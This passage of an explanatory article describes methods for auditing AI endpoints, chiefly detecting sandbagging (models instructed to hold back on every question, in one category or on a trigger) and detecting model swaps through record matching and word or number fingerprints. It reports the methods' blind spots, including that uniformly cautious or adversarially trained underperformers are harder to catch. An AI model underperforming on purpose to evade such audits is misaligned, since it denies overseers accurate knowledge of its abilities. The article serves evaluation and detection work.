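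| Matching records | The claimed model's stored results on the same questions | A swap for a model of equal ability |

The first two audits used models instructed to be unusually cautious on HarmBench, on every question, only in one category of harm, or only when a trigger appeared. HarmBench counts a refusal as a pass, so holding back raised these models' scores. The experiment is therefore closer to the case of a model that seems safer than it is than to the case of a model that hides its skill at chemistry.

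A person-fit threshold set to flag 10% of 171 ordinary models flagged 28 of the 31 runs that held back in one category (90%) and 29 of the 30 that held back in response to a trigger (97%). The method worked about as well in a smaller check with 100 questions instead of 196.

However, person-fit caught only 11 of the 31 runs that held back on every question (35%). This is expected, because a model that is more cautious on every question produces a record that would be normal for a stricter model. Person-fit flagged 7 of the 10 runs that used one version of the instructions, but only 4 of the 21 that used the other two.

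Comparing the model's ability with an earlier estimate closes much of this gap. The auditor gives the model 40 questions and flags it if its estimated ability has changed by more than the error expected from a test of that length. This caught 84% of the runs that held back everywhere, which shifted estimated ability by a median of 1.69 units. The selective kinds of holding back shifted it by only 0.24 to 0.35. The two tests together caught 94% to 97% of runs for all three kinds.

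Those are good results, but there were only about 30 runs of each kind. Even if we treat the runs as independent, the true rate behind the 90% could be anywhere from about 75% to 97%. Using two tests also gives an honest model two chances to be flagged, so their combined false-alarm rate is at least 10%, and probably higher.

The 10% false-alarm rate is a bigger problem when few models hold back. Suppose an auditor uses person-fit on 100 models, five of which hold back in one category. It should flag four or five of them and nine or ten of the other 95, so only about a third of the flagged models would be holding back. Some of the others will be flagged every time because they have an unusual mix of strengths, which a formula that gives each model a single ability score can't represent. A flag is therefore only a reason to look more closely at a model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose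 the 10% rate, which sets how many ordinary models an auditor would re-examine needlessly.

The ability comparison has a different weakness, because it works only if the model didn't hold back on the first test. If it held back both times, its measured ability won't have changed.

### Matching a record to a stored one

A provider could also swap in a model with the same ability. Among 134 models there are 8,911 pairs, and a 40-question ability test could tell the two models apart in 99.5% of them on at least one of the eight benchmarks. The models in the other 41 pairs had practically equal abilities on all eight, and in 17 of these pairs the two models came from different developers.

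Their results on individual questions still differed a lot. The median pair differed on 1,052 of roughly 5,000 questions, and every pair among the 134 models differed on at least 284. Some of this is noise, since results also changed when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated the tests on the same endpoint. A typical endpoint's results changed on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer questions but 25% of TruthfulQA questions, where the automatic marking was less stable. On TruthfulQA alone, that would be about 200 differences between two runs of the same model.

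They therefore compared new results with how much a model's record normally differs between repeat runs. They gave 500 chosen questions to 16 endpoints and matched each endpoint to the stored record it agreed with most. This correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The method also correctly did not separate two other names in the catalogue, which seem to belong to the same model, since their records differed from each other on 8.0–9.4% of questions and from their own repeats on 10.0–10.2%.

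The stored records also showed that an endpoint had changed. Its results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA questions, while resampling suggested that only 2.0% would differ by chance. The 33.6% is much less striking if the baseline is the typical 25% instead.

### What a mismatch doesn't prove

Comparing records tests whether an endpoint still behaves as it did before, not whether it runs the same weights. A provider can change the behavior of the same weights by compressing them, adding instructions or switching inference engines. Pape and colleagues found an 8.9-percentage-point difference in how often DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B gave in to adversarial prompts when only the engine changed. Such a change matters to a user who wants the model to behave as it did when it was tested, even if the provider hasn't swapped anything, but it isn't evidence of fraud.

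A normal record is also weak evidence that a model isn't holding back. All the models in the sandbagging experiment were only instructed to hold back. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that models trained to vary their behavior adversarially would probably be harder to catch, but they didn't test any. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), professional testers could not reliably tell models trained to underperform from honest ones.

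### Worse than guessing

Ignorance can't easily explain a score far below chance on a multiple-choice test. Someone who knows nothing about 500 questions with ten options each will get about 50 right by guessing, give or take 7. Getting only 25 right suggests that they recognized the correct answers and avoided them. Clinicians use this reasoning to detect people who fake memory problems.

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, told three small models to underperform on MMLU-Pro questions in four subjects. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance. The lowest score was 15.6%, compared with 10% for guessing.

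The instruction to do badly had little effect on two of the models. The third, Llama-3-8B, scored lower, but apparently by favoring options E and F rather than by avoiding correct answers. It chose one of those two options 58% of the time, up from about 21% normally. On physics questions where E was correct, it therefore scored 33 points higher with the instruction than without it.

The sandbagging model's physics score fell from 27.4% to 16.6%, which looks like the score of an ordinary weak model. The sandbagging was immediately obvious from the letters it chose, but a correctness record shows only whether each answer was right. Anyone checking for sandbagging should therefore keep the answers as well as the marks.

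The method could still work on other models. When Cacioli asked for the *least* likely answer instead, the two models that had ignored the first instruction scored as low as 2.4% and 3.0% in some subjects. So they could avoid correct answers, but they didn't when told to underperform. Larger models might interpret that instruction differently.

### Identifying a model by its words

If you only need to identify the model behind an endpoint, some tests are cheaper than a benchmark. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) asked 94 models to name things such as a smell, a bird or a villain in one word. Models often give the same obvious answer, but each also has its own answers that it tends to repeat. For a smell, most might answer "lavender" while one keeps answering "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground.

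The method counts how often each model gave each answer in eight earlier tries, and adds 0.1 to every count so that an answer a model hasn't given before doesn't rule it out. Suppose one model gave "petrichor" in six of its eight tries and another never did. If an endpoint returns "petrichor", it is 6.1/0.1 = 61 times as likely to be the first model as the second, going by that answer alone. The method multiplies these ratios over many questions. With forty answers, it identified the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases.

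Parikh then checked 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. The check cost $7.20, and 92 of the endpoints matched the model they claimed to be. The other four show how differently a mismatch can turn out:

- An endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave the answers of Google's Gemma 4. It also called itself Gemma 4 in two of three tries, and it billed three test messages at exactly Gemma 4's rates of 20, 43 and 24 tokens (pieces of text), instead of Maverick's 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was serving the official Llama model but did not explain the token counts.
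- An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 gave the answers of the older Kimi K2. Other providers' copies of K2.5 did the same when Parikh turned their reasoning off, so the likely cause is a setting.
- The remaining two, sold as Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, are unresolved.

The word choices raised the suspicion about Maverick, but the billing records make the case convincing. Without such evidence, a mismatch has many innocent explanations. One is a system prompt, which is text the provider adds before the user's message. In Parikh's tests, even a short one lowered the identification rate by 6 to 16 points. *AgentProv* (2026) shows that system prompts can make text-based tests wrongly flag honest providers, and instead compares which software tools a model uses.

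The numbers a model picks can also help identify it. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, used requests such as "name a random number between 1 and 100" to check the claimed identities of 165 models. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the test rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) tries to identify a model from a single response containing 294 numbers.

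The test in *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to an ordinary benchmark because it asks about obscure facts, but it compares the answers with the claimed model's earlier answers instead of an answer key. A model may give the same wrong number every time, which helps identify it. Among 16 models, the test detected all 155 swaps that the researchers considered economically plausible, with no false alarms in 16 trials where the model had not been swapped. It also flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on resale platforms, although two of those were close to the threshold.

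These fingerprints do not describe what a model can do. Knowing that a model produces the word "petrichor" does not help predict whether it will answer a chemistry question correctly. A fingerprint can also match while the service differs in ways that affect users. Of the 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash in Parikh's audit, 11 reasoned before nearly every answer and three never did, yet only one of the 15 did not match the claimed model. Measuring how much worse the model does on hard maths without reasoning would require giving it hard maths questions and marking the answers.
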